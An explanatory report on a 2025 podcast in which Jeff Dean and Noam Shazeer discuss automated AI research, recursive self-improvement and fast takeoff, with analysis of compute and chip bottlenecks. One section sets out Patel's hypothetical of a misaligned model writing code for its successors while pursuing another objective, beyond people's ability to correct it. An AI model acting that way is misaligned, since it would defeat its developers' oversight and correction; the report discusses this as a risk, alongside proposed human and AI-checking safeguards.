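# Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on automated AI research and fast takeoff (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025)

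## The interview and the three positions

On 12 February 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation of more than two hours with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two engineers who were then leading the development of Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. Much of *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* concerns the history of Google and the design of computer chips. Patel also raised the old question of how fast AI systems could improve if they learned to do AI research and so helped to build better AI systems, and whether people could control the result. Both guests thought a large acceleration was plausible, and neither was much alarmed.

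In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers. They propose ideas, write and run experiments, and judge the results. If this work produces better systems that then take over more of it, the process becomes a loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability that such a loop produces. Fast takeoff means going from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human in months or a few years. The loop relies on compute (the computing power used to train and run models) and algorithmic progress (improved methods that produce a better model from the same compute).

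Dean joined Google in 1999, when it had about 25 employees, and later became its chief scientist. He worked on MapReduce and BigTable, which process and store data across thousands of machines, and on TensorFlow, a toolkit for building neural networks. Shazeer joined at the end of 2000, and Google assigned Dean as his mentor. Shazeer co-invented the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, and modern mixture of experts, which divides a model into specialised parts and sends each piece of input through only some of them. He left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024 to lead the technical side of Gemini with Dean and Oriol Vinyals, as Moyo recounted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026).

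Dean and Shazeer led AI research at Google, whereas most people who had written about intelligence explosions knew the field from the outside or from its junior ranks. They decided which ideas went into a flagship model, had watched many ideas fail, and would have had a say in how far Google let an automated system go. They were also senior employees of a company that sells the technology, which gave them some reason to make its future look large and its dangers manageable. When Patel asked about Google's building plans, Dean said that the chief executive and finance chief would prefer him not to comment. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026 to research methods of building models, according to Chang's *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026). Dean left Google that August after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research, as Constantin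 reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026).

The conversation was probably recorded in December 2024, about two months before it was published, though Patel gives no recording date. Dean says that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, took place "last week" and that Google's Deep Research tool is about a week old. Gemini 2 had just come out, so the Gemini 3, 4 and 5 they discuss are hypothetical.

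### The argument before the interview

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish whether a machine would take a week or a century to design its successor.

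Estimating a rate requires comparing how quickly research gets harder with how quickly AI could add researchers. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made that comparison in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview that Patel published in June 2023, using computer hardware as his example. While the computing power a dollar buys rose about a millionfold, the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A millionfold rise is about twenty doublings and an 18-fold rise is a little over four, so each doubling of effort went with four to five doublings of computing power per dollar.

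Shulman concluded from such figures that progress would accelerate in a world where AI does the research, though some people take them as a sign that it will peter out. In that world, doubling computing power also doubles the workforce, while the next doubling needs only about 16 per cent more labour than the last, and the surplus labour speeds up the work. If speed rises in proportion to that surplus, each doubling takes about 58 per cent as long as the one before, so a doubling that takes twelve months is followed by one that takes seven and another that takes four. An endless series of these doublings would take less than two and a half years in total, but no real process can double endlessly. Shulman thought the ratio had already become somewhat less favourable, and said that any input that fails to grow with the others would eventually hold the loop back.

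He expected software to lead, because a better training method works at once on every chip already in a data centre, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. He also put the start of the explosion earlier than Good had. In his view, it starts when AI tools raise researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 per cent, which in his example might cut the doubling time of software progress from eight months to four. He thought it would be well under way by the time AI matched people at everything. Patel was hesitant in 2023. He doubted that programmers' use of an AI coding assistant amounted to a feedback loop, and he pointed out that a researcher's job takes many different skills.

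A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put dates on the idea in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He estimated that algorithmic progress was making models about three times more efficient every year. He expected the chips of 2027 to be able to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, who would compress a decade of that progress into a year or less, making models about 100,000 times more efficient. He was therefore assuming that roughly a million times more research effort would make research go ten times faster, a ratio he considered conservative. He granted that limited compute for experiments was a serious obstacle and that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate,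 but he thought none of the obstacles he listed was sufficient to stop the acceleration.

### Patel: a mistake nobody can undo

Patel had worked out his argument before he interviewed Dean and Shazeer, who build AI models. He presented it during the discussion of automated chip design. If Gemini 3 takes two years, he suggested, an equivalent jump might then take six months, the next three months, and the one after that a single month, because each model speeds up the search for better algorithms and chips.

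Patel returned to the point in the chapter on fast takeoff, this time with two possible worlds. In one, AI improves slowly over two decades. If a developer gets something wrong, they can fix it in the next version without great harm, because no version is much better than the last. In the other, the feedback loop runs, and the two years between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5 become the most important in human history, as AI goes from a pretty good machine-learning researcher to superhuman intelligence. Patel several times called the second world a possibility, never asserting that it is the real one, and asked what his guests would do differently if they took it seriously.

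Patel said that if Google did the final stages of training on Gemini 3 badly and the model spread misinformation, that would be a bad mistake, but one Google could repair. He was more worried that a misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what its developers intended, might start the loop of AI improving AI. It would write the code for its successors while working towards some other objective. A couple of years later, perhaps sooner, there could be millions of copies of a programmer as able as Dean, and the people who made the original mistake might have no way to undo it. Patel called this "a million evil Jeff Deans" and thought the danger might exceed any other short of nuclear war.

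The argument depends on two premises that Patel did not defend at length: the loop has to run faster than people can notice and correct problems in it, and a flaw in the first model has to pass to its successors rather than fading. His guests could have challenged either premise, but they mostly talked about safeguards.

### Shazeer: "more in the second camp"

When Patel asked whether a rapid explosion of capabilities was possible, Shazeer said "Quite possibly". Of the two worlds Patel offered, he placed himself "more in the second camp" and joked that he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. He said he expected a lot of acceleration but did not address the two-year timetable. His first response to the point about irreparable mistakes was only that more powerful systems require more care. A little later he named his main remedy, which was to have AI models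 check the output of other models.

Shazeer was bolder about the economy. When Patel asked how much computing the world would want for running AI models in 2030, Shazeer started with the share of world GDP that people might choose to spend on it. He said GDP itself would "almost certainly" rise a hundredfold, because artificial engineers would be working to improve things. By then, he said, people would probably have solved their energy and carbon problems, and millions or billions of robots could be building data centres.

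Shazeer put no clear date on any of this. Patel's introduction to the episode says the hundredfold rise is coming "soon", and the question was about 2030. To grow a hundredfold by 2030, the world economy would have to more than double every year. To do it in twenty years, it would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, closer to its recent pace, it would need more than 150 years. Shazeer's figure therefore already assumes something like an intelligence explosion, so it is not a separate reason to expect one.

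The million automated researchers came up in a lighter moment, in the chapter about running all of Google on one model. Dean was describing a future system that grows out of many separately developed parts, and Shazeer remarked that they would need a million automated researchers to invent it all. Dean said, "It's going to be great." Patel's introduction presents this as a call to get the million running in Google's data centre, which is a firmer proposal than anything in the transcript. The remark does fit Shazeer's general view of research as a search through ideas that mostly fail, in which more researchers would help.

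### Dean: "somewhere in the middle"

Dean answered "Yeah" to the question about an explosion, then changed the subject to how reliably models handle problems with many steps. He told Patel that current models could break a problem into five or ten steps and might get a ten-step problem entirely right 80 per cent of the time. He hoped for models that would manage 100 to 1,000 steps and succeed 90 per cent of the time. Each step would have to be far more reliable. If every step has to succeed and steps fail independently, an 80 per cent success rate over ten steps allows one failure in about 45 steps. A 90 per cent rate allows one in about 950 over 100 steps, and one in about 9,500 over 1,000 steps.

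In the takeoff chapter, Dean suggested that models two or three generations on would reach that level, and said he saw no sign of progress slowing before then. He was forecasting what one model could do, not how fast a loop of such models would run, so his "Yeah" is best read as granting that an explosion could happen, without indicating how likely he thought it was. He was also guarded about Shazeer's economics. "I'm not sure I agree completely," he said, adding that it was an interesting thought experiment and that even getting partway there would take a lot of compute.

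Dean described two extreme views of the danger: that AI will surpass people at everything and overwhelm them, and that it will be wonderful and nobody need worry. He put himself "somewhere in the middle". He thought people at either extreme tend to treat the course of AI as something that will simply happen. He wanted to use policy and technical safeguards to steer it towards uses in education and healthcare, and away from a computer with unlimited control over what it can do. He called this "an engineering problem" and compared it to aircraft software, where developers have a good record of building safe systems for a risky task. Patel objected that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of compute and takes out version 1,000 a couple of years later. The objection is fair, since aircraft engineers test a fixed design. Dean eventually replied that a person should decide which of the system's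 discoveries go into the core code.

To explain what steering means in practice, Dean referred to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a paper he wrote with eight others. They look for a course between laissez-faire and government overregulation. They recommend tools that work alongside people, partly because people can then act as safeguards when a system goes wrong. They say developers should aim at fields where cheaper work raises demand enough to create jobs, begin with the drudgery in existing jobs, and allow for the different needs of rich and poor countries. In high-stakes fields, developers should run rigorous trials before wide deployment and keep monitoring afterwards. The paper also sets 18 milestones, including a system that would help an American earning $30,000 a year or less to gain, in three to six months, a skill worth at least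 $15,000 more, and a tutor for every child in the child's own language.

All of this is about present and near-term AI. Cuéllar and colleagues mention the loop in half a sentence, noting that AGI, according to its proponents, could contribute to computer science that makes AGI systems more capable still. They then set the subject aside, saying only that progress on it may accelerate both the benefits and the risks they describe. The paper is therefore a good guide to Dean's temperament and methods, but it helps very little with the case Patel put to him.

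One passage in the paper even counts against him. One lesson it draws from earlier technologies is that harmful side effects are often hard to predict until a technology is in wide use, with social networking as the prime example. Anyone who relies on such lessons needs time to repair a harm after noticing it. Patel's slow scenario allows two decades for that, and his fast one perhaps two years, during which the system would be rewriting itself.

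## How much AI research can be automated

Patel's fast scenario depends on AI systems that can take over most of a researcher's work. Dean and Shazeer never estimated how much AI could take over, but they described the work behind Gemini in enough detail to show which parts it might do.

### From many small experiments to one large model

Researchers start with many ideas and try each one on a small model. Dean said it helps to have a test problem a thousandth of the full size, on which a team can vet 100,000 ideas. An experiment might then take an hour or two instead of two weeks. Shazeer's dream was to wake up with an idea, code it in a day and have the first results within a day. He thought this was very achievable at small scale if the experimental code stayed simple.

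Most ideas fail at this stage. Researchers test the survivors one at a time on larger models, then combine the ones that still help and check that they work together. Shazeer said that about half the time they don't. For example, Dean said, a better way to handle video might conflict with a change in how training updates the model's parameters. Shazeer added that every improvement makes the system more complex, and so slower and riskier, while every researcher wants their own invention included. The ideas that pass go into the recipe for the full-scale training run, which is very expensive and is done once to produce a new flagship model.

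Dean hoped to do all this 100 times faster, with researchers "just gently steering a more automated search process" instead of supervising experiments by hand. He meant the speed of testing ideas, not the speed at which AI improves. Elsewhere he was more modest. He imagined a researcher pointing a model to a paper, asking for a variation on its idea, then glancing over the model's experimental code and approving it. He called this a "nice dream direction" and thought a lot of progress towards it was plausible within a year or two. At the time, AI models were generating 25 per cent of the characters in Google's new code, under human oversight, a figure Dean attributed to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

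Patel had said that people worry about each new generation of models needing perhaps 100 times more compute. Dean thought faster research would matter because hardware and scale explain only part of the gain from one generation to the next. He said algorithmic progress, including changes to model architecture and the mix of training data, contributes equally "and perhaps even more so". If that is right, at least half of each generation's improvement comes from work that automation could speed up without better chips, though the experiments themselves need compute. Dean offered no measurement for this, but he was one of the few people who had seen what went into several generations of Gemini and how much each change helped.

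### What a larger number of tries would buy

Shazeer thought automation would suit problems that call for a lot of exploration, because most ideas in machine learning fail. He said an idea that seems certain to work has a 2 per cent chance if the person who had it is brilliant. If ideas succeed independently at that rate, the chance that at least one works is slightly better than even with 35 ideas and about 87 per cent with 100.

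Those odds depend on the ideas being independent. If an AI system produces ten variations on each of ten basic ideas, and the variations on an idea all succeed or fail together, the 100 experiments amount to only ten tries, and the chance of at least one success falls to 18 per cent. The odds also fall if the system's ideas are worse than those of a brilliant person. If each idea had a 0.2 per cent chance of success, it would take about 1,000 independent tries to get back to 87 per cent. Running enough experiments can make up for mediocre ideas, but it helps much less when the ideas are repetitive.

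Someone or something also has to recognise a success. Shazeer said that most bugs in a training program have no effect, while others make the model worse or better. Dean thought this tolerance was a problem, because a network can learn despite a faulty set-up, so nobody notices the fault. Small experiments will therefore sometimes favour a bad idea. Suppose, using invented rates, that 2 per cent of 100,000 ideas are good, and that a small test passes 80 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. It would pass 1,600 good ideas and 4,900 bad ones. A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave 1,280 good ideas and 245 bad ones. This example shows why Google tests ideas at several sizes, and why a system that only proposed ideas faster would mostly give researchers more false leads to check.

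Patel supposed that the world's AI researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding something as important as the Transformer, and asked what would happen if there were a thousand times as many of them. Dean wondered aloud about "a breakthrough a day", and Shazeer said "Maybe." If discoveries rise in proportion to the number of researchers, there would be 100 a year, or roughly two a week. If they rise with the square root of that number, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries go first, there would be about three a year. Applying Aschenbrenner's assumption that a million times more effort makes research ten times faster gives about one every three years. Only the first of these rates looks much like an explosion, though all are faster than one a decade.

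Shazeer said he didn't know whether research would respond this way, since people hadn't tried the approach much. He complained that everyone wants to run their experiment at the largest scale, which he called "a human problem". An automated researcher need not favor large experiments, so a laboratory might get more from its small ones even before the machine had better ideas than its staff.

### Longer chains of work

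Running an experiment takes many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. At the reliability Dean described to Patel, a model would make an error in about 2.2 per cent of steps. It would complete 100 steps about 11 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in five billion attempts, whereas Dean hoped for 90 per cent.

People seldom work this way, because they notice mistakes and go back to fix them. If a model made errors in 2.2 per cent of its steps, but a check caught 95 per cent of the errors and the model redid those steps, only about 0.11 per cent of steps would end in an uncaught error. That would roughly meet Dean's target for 100 steps without improving the underlying model. Long tasks are therefore much easier to automate when a computer can check whether each step worked.

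Dean's later remarks fit this account. In May 2025 he predicted that AI would work at the level of a junior engineer within a year, according to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a page about his talk at the investment firm's conference. A year later, an interviewer at the start-up investor Y Combinator asked him how the prediction had turned out, but recalled it as the stronger claim that AI had already reached that level. Dean replied that it depends on what "junior engineer" means but that he had been basically right, as 张 reported in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平，推理硬件是下一个关键战场*. He said that, if anything, he had underestimated how quickly models would manage more complex tasks.

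He also said that agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions, could now work for days or even weeks on some problems. His example was rewriting a program from scratch in another programming language to make it faster or more secure. The old program is a very clear specification for the new one, so the agent can check its work against it. Dean and his long-time colleague Sanjay Ghemawat had also written instructions that taught a model to measure how fast some code ran, improve it, measure again and repeat.

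Agents working on less tidy problems often go off course after thirty or forty steps. 张 wrote that Dean had two remedies: giving the model instructions that keep it to familiar methods, and having several agents try different routes while another model judges them and discards the ones that have gone wrong. Both can raise reliability, but the first steers the model away from unfamiliar methods, which is a drawback for a system meant to make discoveries.

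Dean forecast that in 2027 machine-learning systems would improve themselves much more automatically. A system would split a problem into parts, run quick, repeated experiments on each part, and combine the results into a better system. He thought the method would work in almost any field with a measurable goal.

Google DeepMind announced a system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. People give it a program to improve and a way of scoring the result. Gemini models propose changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to build on. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. These savings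 are valuable for a company of Google's size, and in the first case a Gemini model helped to train its successors. But a 1 per cent saving hardly changes how soon the next model arrives, and people chose both the problem and the scoring method.

### Discovery Loop

Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is trying to build the process he described to Patel. He founded it with Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all from Google. The company says on its website that it will start by automating machine-learning research and engineering, and will use the results to improve its own technology before moving into other fields. Its systems are meant to propose experiments, run thousands of them in parallel and learn from the outcomes.

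The founders had worked on similar ideas for years. A decade earlier, Google researchers were using neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a neural network. They had to write complicated code to define which designs the program could consider. According to DeepTech深科技's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), Dean said at a Stanford conference in autumn 2026 that a researcher can now describe the goal in ordinary language. He chose to start with machine learning and chip design because their experiments can run entirely on computers. In medicine or materials science, laboratory equipment and materials limit the pace.

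Dean told the conference that about 20 automated improvement loops were running, and that the long-term goal was to make experts 20 to 50 times more productive. A month later, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion, employed 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops in total. Agents in these loops were working on the company's models and infrastructure, among other things. He added that "based on various metrics" the company was at least ten times as productive per person as anything its founders had seen elsewhere.

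The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because Dean doesn't name the metrics or say which teams he is comparing with. Even without automation, a small group of unusually experienced engineers with plenty of money and none of a large company's meetings might produce far more per person than a typical team. The count of 5,000 loops is also weak evidence, because it measures how often the system tried to improve something, not how often it succeeded or by how much. The company has shown some results to a small group of other firms. Dean was writing to announce an investment and attract recruits, though he acknowledged that "it's early".

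The long-term goal would require automating nearly everything an expert does. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a job becomes 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/100) times faster. Speeding up 90 per cent of the job this much makes the whole job about nine times faster. Making it 20 times faster requires speeding up 96 per cent of the job, and making it 50 times faster requires 99 per cent.

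### Who has the ideas

Deciding what to try may be the last part of AI research to be automated. In an interview reported by 刘 (2026) in *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Quoc Le said that large models are still not very good at coming up with genuinely novel ideas worth testing. At first, people and AI at Discovery Loop will propose ideas together, and the company hopes to automate more of this over time. Le's statement deserves some weight because he has a strong commercial reason to claim the opposite.

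Dean sees a related limit. When the Y Combinator interviewer asked what would be scarce once agents could write all the code, he said taste, meaning knowing which problems to give them. He said models might not be good at this, and he expected people to direct large amounts of AI-assisted computing. That is close to the "gentle steering" of the 2025 interview. It also means the person steering may be supplying one of the hardest parts of the research.

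This is a problem for Shazeer's argument from numbers. If a model mostly proposes variations on familiar ideas, its tries are far from independent, and running a million of them will help less than the formula suggests. Such a model could still be very good at the ordinary improvements that make up much of a new Gemini, because small gains add up and don't each need to be original. It would have more trouble coming up with the next Transformer, which Patel asked about.

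On the other hand, new ideas may need less originality than people suppose. Dean told Patel that many ideas are "partially in the air". A researcher notices several existing results that bear on a problem, adapts them, and then solves whatever is left. Shazeer agreed that the ideas behind the Transformer were in the air to some extent, and mentioned earlier work on attention and on networks with an external memory. If breakthroughs happen this way, a model that has read nearly everything should have an advantage. 刘 reports that Dean has made the same case for Discovery Loop, arguing that one model could have something close to doctoral knowledge of many fields at once, which no person can. That gives some reason to expect models to combine existing results usefully, but solving what is left is closer to what Le says they do badly.

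### Is recursive self-improvement overhyped?

At the Stanford conference, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and Discovery Loop investor, asked Dean this question. She complained that Silicon Valley uses the term far too loosely. Researchers had worked for decades on programs that learn continually or search for better network designs, and she asked what was different now.

Dean answered with an example from medicine, which DeepTech深科技 reported. Suppose an AI system tries out many network designs for a model that reads MRI scans, keeps the most accurate and continues from there. The scan-reading model improves, but the system that proposes the designs gets no better at research. Dean would call this self-improvement, but not recursive self-improvement. The loop is recursive only if the system's discoveries make the system itself a better researcher. By this definition, most of the 5,000 loops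 at Discovery Loop could be useful without being recursive, if they don't improve the agents that run them.

He then explained that automation saves time because a researcher may not look at an experiment that finishes at two in the morning until eight, whereas an automated system can read the results at once and start the next one. In a large project, it can also combine results from different teams without waiting for them to meet. This gain is real but limited, because a week has only about four times as many hours (168) as a 40-hour working week, and researchers already leave experiments running overnight. To make research 100 times faster, a laboratory would also have to run many more experiments side by side, or learn as much from much shorter ones. Dean told Li that the loop could not realistically accelerate without limit, because computers still need time to do the work.

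The best measurement of how much AI has already sped up a leading laboratory appeared at about the same time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used interviews and some internal data to study research at Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors. On a set of clearly measurable tasks, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), DeepTech深科技 reported. METR thought the use of AI in research was probably an important cause. It also found that AI could not yet do highly significant research on its own in the key parts of model training.

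METR's figure of 1.9 can't be compared directly with Dean's 100, because Dean was talking about how fast a laboratory tests ideas, while METR measured how fast the resulting models improved. By Amdahl's law, making a little under half of the work 100 times faster would produce an overall speed-up of 1.9, and so would making all of it 1.9 times faster. METR's figure is consistent with either case, and it may also include gains from other causes, such as more compute. Even so, it is close to the point at which Shulman thought an intelligence explosion would begin, when AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. By his standard, the process may already have started, with people still doing the most important research.

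## What would still slow the feedback loop

In Patel's schedule, equal jumps in models take two years, then six months, three months and one month. A laboratory whose models improve about twice as fast as before is well short of that pace. Going from 24 months to one would require making the whole process of building a model 24 times faster, and Dean and Shazeer named several steps that would be hard to speed up.

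### The full-scale run

Shazeer said automation would not speed up experiments at the largest scale. He called these "N = 1" experiments because each has a sample of one. They cost too much for researchers to do ten runs with a new idea and ten without. Instead, he said, a lot of brilliant people sit in a room and study the result until they see why it is or isn't working. Dean's remedy was more and better hardware.

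Patel said a training run takes three to five months, and neither guest corrected him. A lab can shorten a run by using more chips at once. It can also start a new run every month while earlier ones continue, but the runs have to share the chips, and researchers can't apply what they learn from one run in June to another that started in March.

Suppose a generation takes 24 months, of which researchers spend 16 searching for ideas and eight combining them, training the model and testing it. If the search becomes a hundred times faster, it takes about five days, and the generation takes 8.2 months. Even an instant search would leave eight months of other work, so faster search alone can't make the whole process more than three times faster. Patel's six-month jump would require the other steps to take less time too.

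Combining ideas could even get slower. It already goes wrong about half the time, and someone then has to find out why. Ten improvements make 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred make 4,950, so a system that finds good ideas faster creates more of this work. Testing combinations also requires larger models than screening ideas does. An AI system might predict many of the conflicts from the code, but it would still need experiments to confirm its predictions.

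The search also uses a lot of compute. If each of Dean's thousandth-scale tests takes a thousandth of the compute of a full-scale run, testing 100,000 ideas would take as much compute as 100 full-scale runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. If all the training money went to one run, the research budget would pay for about 333 of Dean's tests.

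Dean may have meant tests that use less compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. A model a thousandth of the size, trained on a thousandth of the data, needs a millionth of the compute, so 100,000 such tests would use a tenth as much compute as a full-scale run. But results from a very small model are a less reliable guide to what will happen in a large one.

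### New chips

Dean said roughly 18 months pass between deciding to build a chip and sending the design to its manufacturer, TSMC, which then needs about four months to make it. He hoped that a few people with an automated search could replace the 150 who now work on a design. Cutting design to three weeks would shorten the 22-month cycle to under five months. Even if design took no time, the cycle would still take four months, which is 5.5 times faster than now. He said the most advanced chips take three to five months to make, and that this time is growing because they have more layers of metal. Patel accepted that a feedback loop that includes new chips can't run faster than the chips can be made. A jump that takes one month would have to happen without new chips.

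Dean was more interested in how a shorter cycle would improve the designs. Engineers now have to guess which machine-learning methods people will use in two to two and a half years. If they only had to look six to nine months ahead, they could build more specialised chips with less risk.

Google already had a tool for part of this work, but outside experts disputed how good it was. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a paper in *Nature* on a system that learns to arrange the large blocks of a chip. They reported that in under six hours it matched or beat layouts that could take human engineers months. Google later named the system AlphaChip and used its layouts in several generations of its TPU chips. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better.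 In November 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the system on other chips and had used far less compute.

Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not whether the best commercial tools would have done as well. The dispute has limited bearing on the feedback loop because layout is one stage of an 18-month process. Engineers also have to decide what the chip should do, write its logic and check that the logic is correct.

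By 2026 general-purpose AI models were doing some hardware work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. The benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 fields, including chip design. But such devices are much simpler than an advanced processor, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how many months a company would save.

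### More thinking from the same chips

Better software doesn't have to wait for any of this. Dean pointed out that new algorithms can run on existing chips, and Shazeer said that this side of the work "can move fast".

Shazeer expected much of the near-term "takeoff" to come from inference-time compute, the compute a trained model uses while it works on a question. He estimated that a very large model performs about a trillion operations per token (a word or part of a word) and that each operation costs about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, so a dollar buys a million tokens. A paperback costs about a dollar per 10,000 tokens, which made using a model about 100 times cheaper than reading a cheap book. He put it at least a million times cheaper than hiring a software engineer. Developers could let a model reason for much longer, or try many solutions, at a price people would still pay. If the model was doing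 AI research, its work would improve without another training run.

Developers have since used up much of that room. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a dollar buys 25,000 tokens, only 2.5 times as many as in Shazeer's paperback. His figure for language models was the cost of computing, so Anthropic's price looks worse partly because it includes profit. The model also uses many more tokens. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks that it led in November 2026, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026).

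However, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. For example, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

Shazeer was probably right about where the next gains would come from, but the supply of chips also limits longer reasoning. Dean said that ten times more compute gave better answers, though he wanted a bigger improvement for the money. If every tenfold increase gives the same improvement, four such improvements take 10,000 times the compute. Dean also expected customers to want much more compute, with some requests needing 50 to 1,000 times as much as before. Those requests would compete with the laboratory's own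 experiments for chips.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Automation could give a laboratory far more researchers long before it could get far more chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When *σ* is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, scarce compute limits effective research effort however many researchers there are.

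The table shows what happens to total research effort if compute stays fixed and both inputs start out equally important.

| Increase in researchers | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

Whitfill and Wu put this into a model of how algorithms improve:

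d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *F* is the research effort produced by compute *K* and labour *L* (including AI researchers). The constant *θ* sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If *φ* is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

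When *σ* is above 1, software alone can produce an explosion if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. Earlier estimates are mixed but suggest this is possible. When *σ* is below 1, *φ* itself has to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

To estimate *σ*, they looked at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as the prices of the two changed. They got opposite answers from the 27 yearly observations, depending on how they measured compute. They estimated *σ* at 2.58 using raw compute, which would mean researchers could easily replace compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to full scale. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this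 one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still didn't replace experiments with more staff.

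The data aren't enough to tell which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff figures also don't separate researchers from other employees.

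Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, are more optimistic about what extra thinking can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological research in general. In its model, a 1 per cent rise in cognitive labour raises research effort by about 0.7 per cent, a figure based on labour's share of research spending. A hundredfold rise in cognitive labour would then give about 25 times the effort, even with no more equipment or physical labour. However, the model assumes there is no ceiling by setting *σ* at 1. A more recent model of a software-only explosion, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

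A better reason to expect software to be enough is that AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a factor for how well people can extrapolate from small tests to full-size models. If that factor stays fixed, it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the same compute would support more and more useful experiments. Fewer of Shazeer's largest-scale runs would also end in surprises.

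Evidence from Anthropic suggests that limited compute slows the loop without stopping it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times faster to double the pace of overall progress. This is because better algorithms are only one source of progress, researchers need compute to test them, and the easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's calculation assumes that *σ* is 1, so the agreement is only weak evidence about the true value of *σ*.

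### The schedule against the record

The gaps between Gemini generations show little sign of shrinking the way Patel described. Gemini 1 appeared in December 2023, Gemini 2 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Gemini 4 was out by October 2026, so the gaps are about 12, 11 and 11 months. Gemini 3 took less than half the two years in Patel's example, but Gemini 4 didn't follow much faster. Google released several variants of Gemini 4 that autumn, including Carbon and Neon, but these are versions of one generation, not successive generations weeks apart.

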